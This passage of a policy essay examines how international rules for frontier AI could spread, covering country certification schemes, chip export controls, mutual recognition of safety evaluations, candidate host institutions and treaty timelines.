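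Companies attach conditions to their promises too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. A company has good reason to want this option, since it could otherwise lose business to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. But it also means one careless developer can loosen the rules for others.

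### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries. Certified countries would restrict trade with the others, making it costly to stay out.

1. A group of states agrees minimum safety standards and founds an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for large training runs (their example is 10^24 calculations), for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
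3. The organisation checks whether the state has passed these laws and is able to enforce them. The state's own regulator inspects the companies, though a small country could ask the organisation to do this for it.
4. Certified states ban the import or sale of AI products if an uncertified country had any part in the supply chain.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
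6. The founders make these bans a condition of certification, so that a state that stops enforcing them loses its own certificate.

The sixth step deals with a common weakness of trade penalties, that each member would prefer the others to bear the cost of imposing them. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others could follow. The arrangement might then shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

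Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. An airline that wants to fly to New York therefore has a reason to press its own government for better oversight. Enforcement is easier in aviation, however, because an aircraft has to land in the country it serves.

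### Who could enforce it

Only a few governments could make the bans hurt.

The United States has the most influence over chips, and it has restricted exports of advanced ones to China since October 2022. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each good on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes allowing only countries with approved safety rules to import the most advanced chips.

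Restricting chip exports would put heavy pressure on a country that buys all its chips abroad, but few such countries train frontier models. China does train them, and is investing heavily in making its own chips. Ansari cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. The controls also don't let a seller verify who is using a chip after the sale. Importing countries may resent a system that gives chip-producing states, above all the United States, so much control over them.

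Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could refuse customers without a licence. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. But a developer could divide its work among several providers. In one calculation that Ansari reports, a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations could pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22. To catch this, providers in different countries would have to compare records, which their customers and privacy laws might not allow.

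The EU is best placed to control sales, because the European Commission can already withdraw a model from the market. The EU's testing requirements probably reach other countries through the Brussels effect, although a developer can vary some safeguards by country or launch later in Europe. But EU law regulates individual developers and models, so a ban based on a developer's home country would need new legislation. Such a ban would also treat WTO members differently, so the EU would have to defend it under an exception such as the one for essential security.

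A ban covering whole supply chains would be even harder to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car whether engineers used an uncertified AI model to help design it.

The largest uncertified country might be the United States. Members would then have to stop buying from most of the leading developers, which would cost them more than boycotting a country that exports little AI. The simulated climate club achieved much less when the EU started it alone, and an AI certification scheme without the United States would probably do worse, because its members would lose their main suppliers.

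### Copying a threshold or joining a text

Governments have already copied one part of frontier AI rules from one another, the threshold of training computation above which a rule applies. These thresholds spread within about two years, without a treaty or anyone's permission. The American order of 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the EU's law sets its threshold at 10^25, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 also used 10^26 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Belfield also cites a draft Chinese law as an example.

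The duties attached to the thresholds have been less durable. Of the American, European and Californian texts, only the EU's is in force. Two countries can also adopt the same threshold but impose very different duties on the companies that cross it.

Accession is a less promising route for now because there is little to join. A country can become subject to all of the EU's law only by joining the EU. The Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force and leaves out much frontier development. If a stronger treaty let each party veto newcomers, as DEPA does, whichever of the United States and China joined first could keep the other out.

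### Relying on another country's evaluation

Under an international agreement, governments would probably have to accept one another's test results. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a government institute may be able to run its most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require security clearances and access to a model's internal workings.

Suppose the American institute tests whether an American model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Japan wants to rely on the result. Japan would first need to know which model the Americans tested. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that developers make almost weekly updates to their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A test result from March may not apply to the model on sale in June, so Japan would also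 need a rule on which changes require a new test.

Japan would also need to know how the testers worked, because small changes in a test's set-up can alter the score. A tester who can only type questions learns less than one who can examine and adjust the model. So the Americans would have to disclose their method and their level of access, without publishing details that could help someone build the weapon.

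The two governments would then have to agree on what the result means. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to an amateur. Reassuring results would therefore be more useful to Japan than alarming ones, but only if Japan trusted the Americans to have drawn out the model's full abilities.

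Japan would want a way to check the testers. It could send observers, as the FDA did with European inspectors, or repeat a sample of the tests itself.

Even then, Japan should not treat the result as proof that the model is safe. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute said that evaluations could not yet serve as certification. The institute still sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

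Governments could start by accepting one another's test data and leaving each regulator to draw its own conclusions, as they do under the OECD's chemical testing scheme. They could also start with audits of a developer's security and risk procedures, which are more standardised in other dangerous industries. Ball similarly argues for regulating companies instead of individual models, because companies change more slowly than their models. For the same reason, foreign certificates would last longer if they covered companies, although a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

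### Which body could take in the rules

To spread as the Tokyo Round codes did, an AI rule would need a larger treaty or body to incorporate it, and the decision rules differ for each candidate.

| Possible host | Vote needed | Whom the result would bind |
|---|---|---|
| WTO, through Annex 4 | No objection from any member | Members that accept the agreement |
| UN General Assembly | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Nobody directly; a treaty it adopts binds those that ratify it |
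| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member | All UN members, if the Council chooses |
| G20 | Consensus by custom | Nobody |
| A new organisation | Whatever its founders agree | States that join |

No single state can block the General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot impose duties on unwilling states. The Security Council can impose such duties, but China and the United States can each veto them. The WTO package brought in reluctant states because the largest traders left the old treaty, withdrawing its benefits from countries that stayed out of the new one. There is no earlier AI treaty whose benefits governments could withdraw in the same way.

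Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation they propose should belong to the UN. The permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but they disagree more about AI and might use inspections to learn one another's technical secrets. One option is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats would give the United States and China a reason to take part, but other countries would have reason to object.

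The record so far suggests that an international body hosting the rules would weaken them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments have added AI to the work of existing bodies and created new ones for it, and that both kinds of body have mostly produced soft law. Only a few states take part continuously in the most important of these efforts.

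A host might also leave out military AI. The EU's law exempts systems intended only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exemptions in other countries. Trager and colleagues accept this limit because they expect military arms control to take longer. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty to cover military models too. Their design is safer if a military model could cause the same accident as a civilian one, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

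### What differs from banking and trade

The Basel Committee's founders included the governments of the main financial centres, whereas the leading AI developers are in two rival states, the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A channel for incidents is easier to agree on than common rules because neither government has to accept the other's standards or inspectors.

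Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A regulator can close a foreign bank's branch, but, as Ansari notes, nobody can recall or repair a model once people have copied it. Users can often remove its safeguards with little computing power. Rules on such models therefore have to work before release, in the developer's own country. A group of states whose rules cover nine of the ten leading developers could still fail to keep a dangerous model out of its members' territory if the tenth published one.

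Harm from an AI model can reach countries that had no part in building it or agreeing the rules. For example, someone could use a model from one country to design a pathogen in a second and release it in a third. Members therefore have a stronger reason to recruit outsiders than members of most trade agreements do, but outsiders also have a reason to free-ride.

Uncertainty makes this problem worse. Mengesha draws on experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to prevent a disaster. When they do not know how much money is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Governments face a similar uncertainty about AI, since they disagree about which abilities would make a model too dangerous.

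Tests and thresholds for AI models also go out of date quickly, whereas a capital ratio from 1988 was still meaningful in 2005. Many AI thresholds were based on the computing power used in initial training, and Ball notes that they missed later models that gained much of their reasoning ability from further training.

### How long the earlier rules took

In 2024 Belfield expected each leading company to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Releases are probably more frequent, since companies also update existing models, but the estimate is good enough for a rough comparison.

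| Step | Years | Frontier training runs per company in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Round codes, from signature to binding all WTO members | 16 | 16 to 32 |
| Basel I, from agreement to use in more than 120 countries | 17 | 17 to 34 |
| EU–US medicines annex, from signature to a working version | About 20 | 20 to 40 |
| UN cybercrime treaty, from the vote to start talks to adoption | 5 | 5 to 10 |
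| Costa Rica's entry into DEPA, from request to membership | Almost 4 | 4 to 8 |

Even the faster cases are slow compared with the growth of frontier AI. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued through five years of talks, it would double ten times, or increase about a thousandfold. A threshold that covered only the largest model at the start would, by the end, cover models trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the leading ones.

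A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers find ways to get the same abilities with fewer resources. Ball expects an expensive ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. So negotiators would need to agree on how to change the threshold and who decides, instead of fixing it in the treaty.

Checking compliance through chips would also take years to set up. Ansari assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or enforce AI rules, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use. In those five and a half to eight years or so, other countries may learn to make advanced chips and the present suppliers may lose their influence.

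But the comparison is partly unfair, because AI rules don't have to reach 120 countries to matter. Belfield estimates that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. An agreement between the few states that host them could cover nearly all frontier training as soon as it took effect. States can also agree soft rules faster than treaties. The evaluation network published its principles 15 months after it was founded, although they require much less than a treaty would.

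The advantage of having few developers may not last. If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls sharply every year, companies in more countries will be able to match earlier frontier models. Rules among a few states can therefore delay the danger, but they will cover a smaller share of dangerous models each year unless more states adopt them.

### Five views on where to begin

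States could start with a small group and keep the rules compatible. A small group can agree sooner, and its members may trust one another with sensitive information. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a smaller group while wider talks continue, partly because a working club may push others to agree. A tested draft can also shape a later treaty, as the Budapest Convention did. The Greek news site Enikos reports in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) that Politico has described Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing".

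Trager and colleagues also warn that a club would have less legitimacy with other states, which might be less inclined to follow its standards. To keep the rules compatible, the club would need to share its definitions and test methods with outsiders, including China, before each side has built laws and institutions around its own versions. It could share incident reports and test formats, but not details that would help someone misuse a model.

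The main argument for including China from the start is that the rules would otherwise leave out one of the two countries with leading developers. Scholefield and colleagues say that an effective treaty would have to include both China and the United States. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Britain's G20 plan. China also objects to groups that leave it out, and has the means to build alternatives.

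The usual objection to admitting a reluctant power early is that doing so weakens the rule. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators stripped of most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. In AI, the reluctant power could be either the United States or China. It seems better to bring both into a narrow agreement on reporting incidents and keeping control of advanced systems, and to leave stricter duties to a smaller group.

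Domestic rules should come first, because an international body can only certify regulators that already exist. Belfield proposes that governments first require risk assessments before large training runs, better security, reports from data centres and independent tests before release. An international agency would then monitor these national systems, and access to advanced chips would depend on its approval. The medicines annex supports this order, since the FDA agreed to assessments it did not have the staff to carry out.

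According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This might prevent British rules from later clashing with those of other countries. But it leaves Britain asking others to accept duties it has not yet imposed on its own companies, and the talks could take years.

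The objection to starting with domestic rules is that governments may hesitate to act alone for fear of driving developers abroad. If they do act, they may each adopt a different system and find it expensive to change. Ball proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers, who would in return gain protection from some lawsuits. An American scheme of that kind and the EU's public regulator could each work well at home but not accept each other's certificates.

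**A treaty could bind only when certain conditions are met.** It could wait to take effect until enough states have joined, as the technology agreement waited for states covering about 90% of trade. Or it could take effect at once but impose its heaviest duty only after a particular finding, as Scholefield and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, developers of models above a threshold would have to undergo audits, and governments would have to pause a model's development if the safety institutes found an unacceptable risk.

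A government that doubts the danger could sign such a treaty and give up little, because it would not expect the pause to happen. One that fears the danger would get a promise before a crisis gave anyone a reason to back out. But the finding would depend on tests that cannot yet give confident answers, and the government hosting the developer would have to carry out the pause against its own economic interest.

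If a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined, one country may be able to block it. In tax, the United States alone holds enough points to do so. An AI treaty could avoid giving one country that power, but it would achieve much less if it started without the country that has most of the leading developers.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a single global institution for AI could be slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries agreed tariff cuts of 26% in eight months, while the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree cuts of 38% among 125 parties. They warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better efforts and its failure could discredit later ones. Before deciding whether to centralise, they recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps on their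 own.

Waiting hurts some countries more than others. A poor country can't send experts to every AI meeting, and Cihon and colleagues find that the United States has led most successful attempts to move an issue to a more favourable forum. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of gases that spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and governments took decades to correct this. National laws and rival organisations can also become harder to merge the longer governments wait.

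Cihon and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against a permanent, all-purpose AI agency than against a small body with one task, such as keeping a common format for incident reports. They suggest regular renegotiation or expiry dates to keep rules from becoming fixed. But the WTO's moratorium on e-commerce duties lapsed because renewing it required everyone's agreement. An AI treaty could instead keep each test in force until two-thirds of the parties adopt a better one.
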